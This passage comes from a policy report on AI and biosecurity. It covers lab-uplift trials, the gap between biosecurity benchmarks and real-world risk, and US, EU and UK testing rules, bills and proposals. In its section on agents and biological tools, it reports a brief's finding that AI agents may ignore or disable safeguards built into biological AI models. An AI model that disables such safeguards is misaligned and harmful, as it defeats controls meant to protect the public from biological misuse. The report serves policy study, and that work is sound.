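| The same, with strong safeguards on AI and compulsory synthesis screening | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists on the test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey therefore implies a risk of 1.5% a year, five times the baseline. Yet the novices in Active Site's trial had access to o3, among other models, and gained little from it. Either the test is a weaker indicator of real danger than the experts assumed, or the danger comes mainly from people more skilled than those novices.

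Although forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test, they overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues report that a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the language-model group and 12% of the internet group to complete the trial's core tasks.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters surveyed after the trial thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found fivefold uplift. Their estimates of the risk moved closer together once they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

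### The gap between test scores and real-world risk

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, has reviewed hundreds of papers on this problem. He writes in a post introducing the review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), that the review is mostly about what evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. The two trials from February 2026 show how wide this gap can be. Language models more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer tasks but made no clear difference to whether they could finish the core work in a laboratory.

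One reason is that many tests consist of clear questions with known answers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from the tidy images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily work. Choosing what to do next may be even harder. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI systems the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right experiment to run next. Their responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, so a user with some expertise might get much more from them than a novice. The scoring treats the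 laboratory's own decision as correct, though another choice might have been just as good.

Test scores can also understate the risk, especially when an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps with little supervision) operates other software. Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND (2026) report in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents based on language models can already begin to use biological AI models, which could reduce the expertise people need. This supports Pannu and colleagues' early concern that language models and biological models would become more dangerous together.

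*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security does, about testing models one at a time. It also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable safeguards built into a biological tool. If so, a biological AI model found safe when a person uses it might not be safe when an agent does.

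Automated laboratories could take over some of the manual work that novices failed at in Active Site's trial, which adds another uncertainty. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), Turner discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn written requests into experiments and run them on machines. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some breakdowns. The demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, not living cells, and the researchers did not measure how much the system would help a novice.

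## What governments have done since

Pannu and colleagues wrote the *Nature* comment for governments, but it is hard to show that any government acted because of it. The clearest citations are in the group's own later work, such as the submission of December 2024. Several later policies resemble the group's proposals, but others were asking for similar things. ECO Magazine's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act Introduced to Support US Leadership* reports that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 reflected four recommendations from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a separate body that advises Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, describes the main US policies without mentioning the comment.

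Where governments have acted on testing, they have mostly dealt with general-purpose models, such as large language models, and not with biological AI models.

| Government | Must developers test for biological risk? | Does this cover biological AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No, testing is voluntary | No testing rule covers them |
| European Union | Yes, for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk | Not if people use them only for scientific research |
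| United Kingdom | No, testing is voluntary | Government testing concentrates on leading general-purpose models |

### Testing in the United States

When the comment appeared, the US federal government had already begun some of the work it called for. In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute had asked for advice on the safety of chemical and biological AI models, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made its submission in response. Pannu and colleagues note that a national security memorandum from the same month directed the Defense Department to advance classified evaluations of whether AI models could contribute to deliberate biological threats. The 2023 executive order on AI also required developers to tell the Commerce Department about models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training passed the order's computing threshold, but it did not require them to pass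 a test.

That duty ended with the order in January 2025. By May, developers had trained genomic models large enough for the duty to have applied.

The institute survived but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Companies kept working with it voluntarily. For example, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes partnerships with CAISI and its British counterpart.

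The AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI help build evaluations for national-security risks, and that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. That August, the Center for Health Security published a biosecurity guide to the plan. The plan had no legal force, but its recommendation on DNA became federal policy in November 2026. Public progress on evaluations has been slower.

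ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre, CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could affect the centre's findings, while others hope that it will gain influence and money.

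The first benchmark from CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, covers chemistry. The government chose that subject when Scale asked which area of national security to start with, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 dual-use questions, meaning that the answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dual-use. Scale says it could build similar tests in other fields, but written questions would not work for most biological AI models.

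The White House has gone furthest on hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that set up a classified assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities. If a model passes a classified threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the first outside release, though the developer can refuse. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the White House had completed the testing framework by early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

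This process has two features that Pannu and colleagues want for biology: a threshold set in advance and a test before release. It also shows a drawback of the secrecy they recommend for detailed results. The Federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It wants research centres that take no money from AI developers to check the assessments. The Center's proposal to give outside experts secure access to the full details of biological tests would address the same problem.

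Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that on 29 September 2026 the White House published an AI safety accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies voluntarily committed to independent assessments and stronger internal controls on risks such as biosecurity, but they largely decide what those controls should be. The accord therefore does not settle which biological harms matter most or what result is unacceptable, which Inglesby and his colleagues wanted governments to decide. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The universities that build many biological AI models did not sign the accord.

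### Rules for laboratories and DNA suppliers

Two other US policies of 2026 deal with biology directly, but they regulate what happens after a model has produced a design. The White House released the first in July, under an order to revise or replace the May 2024 policy on dual-use research, from which Pannu and colleagues took their testing categories. The new policy restricts high-risk life sciences research. The Congressional Research Service explains that it applies when researchers plan to make or modify a dangerous agent based on computer work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building a model that could design new agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern, such as one from a country the government distrusts.

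The policy could prevent the accident Inglesby described, in which a scientist makes a virus that a model has designed, but it would not stop the scientist from publishing the design or the model. Pannu and colleagues had praised the 2024 policy partly because it recommended oversight of computational models that could help people design dangerous pathogens.

The second policy, on synthesis screening, was released on 5 November. Anyone with federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent agency, will write the standards and the tests for suppliers. The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers. This is close to what Baker wanted when he called DNA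 synthesis the right place to regulate. However, it is not the law that he and Inglesby later asked Congress for, and it does not cover buyers without federal money.

### Congress

Pannu (2025) made the group's case to Congress in December 2025, at a House hearing on AI and biology. She recommended that Congress give CAISI the authority to define the narrow subset of biological AI models that pose risks to society, and the resources to track them. The main bills of 2026, however, take other approaches.

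| Bill | What it would do | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Make developers of the most powerful models submit them for government testing before release | Sponsors pressed for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Impose risk-management duties and independent evaluation on leading developers | Went to House committees in July 2026 |
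| Bill on the federal AI standards centre | Put CAISI into law and authorise its funding | House Science Committee advanced it in June 2026 |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Give the White House 90 days to assess biosecurity oversight | Introduced in 2026 |
| S. 3952 | Have NIST develop AI standards and evaluation tools, and guard against uses of AI for biological and other threats | Introduced |
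| S. 4363 | Have the next biodefence threat assessment cover engineered biology | Introduced |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (S. 4069) | Set standards that make biological data easier to use in AI | Introduced in March 2026 |
| Web of Biological Data Act | Give US researchers easier access to biological data | Introduced in June 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service reported in mid-November that Congress had enacted no law giving agencies broad powers over AI. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

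The Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to the compulsory testing that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Science*. The bill, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department run the tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says that developers whose systems passed a set level of computing power would have to take part. Like the higher threshold in the *Science* article, this threshold would probably miss most biological AI models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on the senators' push for a vote.

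The FRONTIER Act would also base its duties on the developer, varying them by the developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incidents it lists include a model helping someone develop or release biological weapons. This casualty threshold is far below the scale of a pandemic, so the bill does not give pandemic-scale risk the priority that Pannu and colleagues want. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no step after the bill went to committee.

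Obernolte, a California Republican, also sponsored the bill that would put CAISI into law. The House Science Committee advanced it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An earlier draft of a wider bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included a section on the centre. A permanent legal basis would make the centre harder for a new administration to abolish, but would not by itself give it the authority over biological models that Pannu requested.

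The bills most specific to biology are largely about making better use of data. The Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Ensure American Leadership in AI and Biotech* (2026) presents biological data as a strategic asset for which the United States lacks national standards. NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) makes a similar case for the Web of Biological Data Act, although it also mentions protecting the data. Common standards need not conflict with the Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose, because those levels would leave most biological data unrestricted. But if Congress makes pathogen data easier to use before anyone has sorted it by risk, it could help developers train the models that worry the group most.

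The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act begins with an assessment of who is responsible for what. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* supports it on the grounds that the United States lacks clear, accountable oversight of biological risks.

Some companies now want binding rules that they would have to follow. Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports both data bills and the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent evaluators, and that it was campaigning for compulsory national safety requirements. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that leading developers test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Both companies can afford to test their models, so their support is weak evidence of how much the rules would burden a university laboratory.

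### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has gone further than the United States by making some testing compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks they find. The EU's AI Office enforces these duties. However, the Act excludes models developed and used only for scientific research. This protects scientific freedom and spares academics from rules written mainly for commercial products.

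For biological AI models, the exclusion covers much of what the comment warns about. It depends on what a model is for, whereas the comment calls for oversight based on what a model can do. A university could build a model that designs more transmissible viruses, use it only for research and remain outside the Act. Inglesby's example of an accident also takes place entirely within research. The Center for Health Security published its criticism in November 2025 under the title *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law — For Now*.

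Removing the exclusion would not cover every worrying model, because many biological AI models perform a single task and might not count as general-purpose even if a company sold them.

The United Kingdom relies on expertise and voluntary cooperation. In November 2023, a year before the comment appeared, it set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test leading AI models, particularly for chemical, biological and cyber capabilities. The institute has also released Inspect, free software for evaluating language models. But Pannu and colleagues pointed out in May 2025 that neither the British nor the US government had yet released standard methods for biosecurity evaluations.

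In October 2026 the British government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives the total funding as up to £300 million, of which £100 million is government money. OpenAI is to contribute £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to contribute up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

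The lab will be an independent non-profit. It will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster. The announcement also gives it a broad mission to help the country understand and prevent biological threats, but does not mention testing AI models. Better detection and faster vaccines would help against any outbreak, whether or not AI contributed to it, but they would not show whether a model is safe to release. If the lab later took on testing, it would need a way to stay independent of the two companies that supply most of its resources.

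### Competing priorities

Several proposals from 2026 accept that the risk is real but would spread governments' effort well beyond tests and safeguards for AI models.

RAND, where two of the comment's authors worked, published a report in August recommending nine measures. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* groups them into controlling access to sensitive information, making materials harder to obtain, looking for signs of misuse and deterring attackers. Preparing the health system for an outbreak counts as deterrence, because an attacker has less to gain if the response is quick. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

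The argument for using several layers of defence is that each has a known weakness. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that no single measure can close the gaps that open models and AI-designed sequences create. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), likewise treats the governance of AI models as one part of a programme that ranges from monitoring for outbreaks to tracing who caused them. Model testing therefore has to compete for money and attention with measures that also work against natural diseases, though this does not make testing unnecessary.

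Openness in science is the main thing governments could lose. Guerra is most concerned about open biological tools and data, including those from universities, because drug companies already keep much of theirs private. But other scientists rely on these open resources to find cures. She wants large projects to produce the biological data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access so that only legitimate scientists can use the datasets that are easiest to misuse. Pannu's group reached much the same compromise with its data levels. The compromise depends on officials keeping the restricted part small and approving researchers quickly, which no government has yet shown it can do for AI training data.

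GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by a research organisation that studies AI policy, argues that governments have concentrated too much on deliberate misuse. AI is likely to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people who attempt it, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. More work by less prepared people could mean more accidents, even if nobody intends harm. GovAI recommends four first steps:

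- requiring proof of good safety practice before people can use AI models with high-risk biological abilities
- keeping a central register of accidents and near misses that involve AI and biology
- making insurers, funders and investors consider a laboratory's safety standards
- setting containment standards for automated laboratories, including conditions for stopping an experiment

Pannu and colleagues also want accidents taken seriously, but they would have testers start with the rare event that could cause a pandemic, whereas GovAI expects laboratory accidents to be frequent and mostly minor. GovAI's measures may be easier for governments to adopt, because safety training and accident reports are useful even if fears about AI prove exaggerated. The register could also show what goes wrong when people use these models in real laboratories, which evaluations cannot.

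In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi is more concerned with when governments should act. He recalls a night in 2023 when bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed to alert the president if there was sustained spread between people. Hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised waiting. He wants similar triggers for AI, each with a response that officials have chosen in advance.

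He proposes three triggers. The first is evidence that someone without advanced expertise has used AI to solve an experimental problem that used to require an expert's judgement. The second is an order for a worrying AI-generated sequence, or an attempt to run one through an automated laboratory. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. A chatbot's answer to a dangerous question would not count, which fits the evidence that high scores on written tests do not translate directly into success in the laboratory.

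Some of the actions Panjabi pairs with triggers are ways to detect those triggers. He wants independent expert testing of models before release, tools that trace the output of biological design software, and wider screening of DNA orders. He notes that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening has not advanced since January. Governments would need all of these measures in place before a trigger could work, and would still have to decide how to respond when one was met. Waiting for a signal is also riskier with a transmissible agent than with most threats, since the order for a sequence might be the last warning before someone makes the agent. Panjabi's triggers would therefore work better alongside tests of the models, which could give officials an earlier warning.
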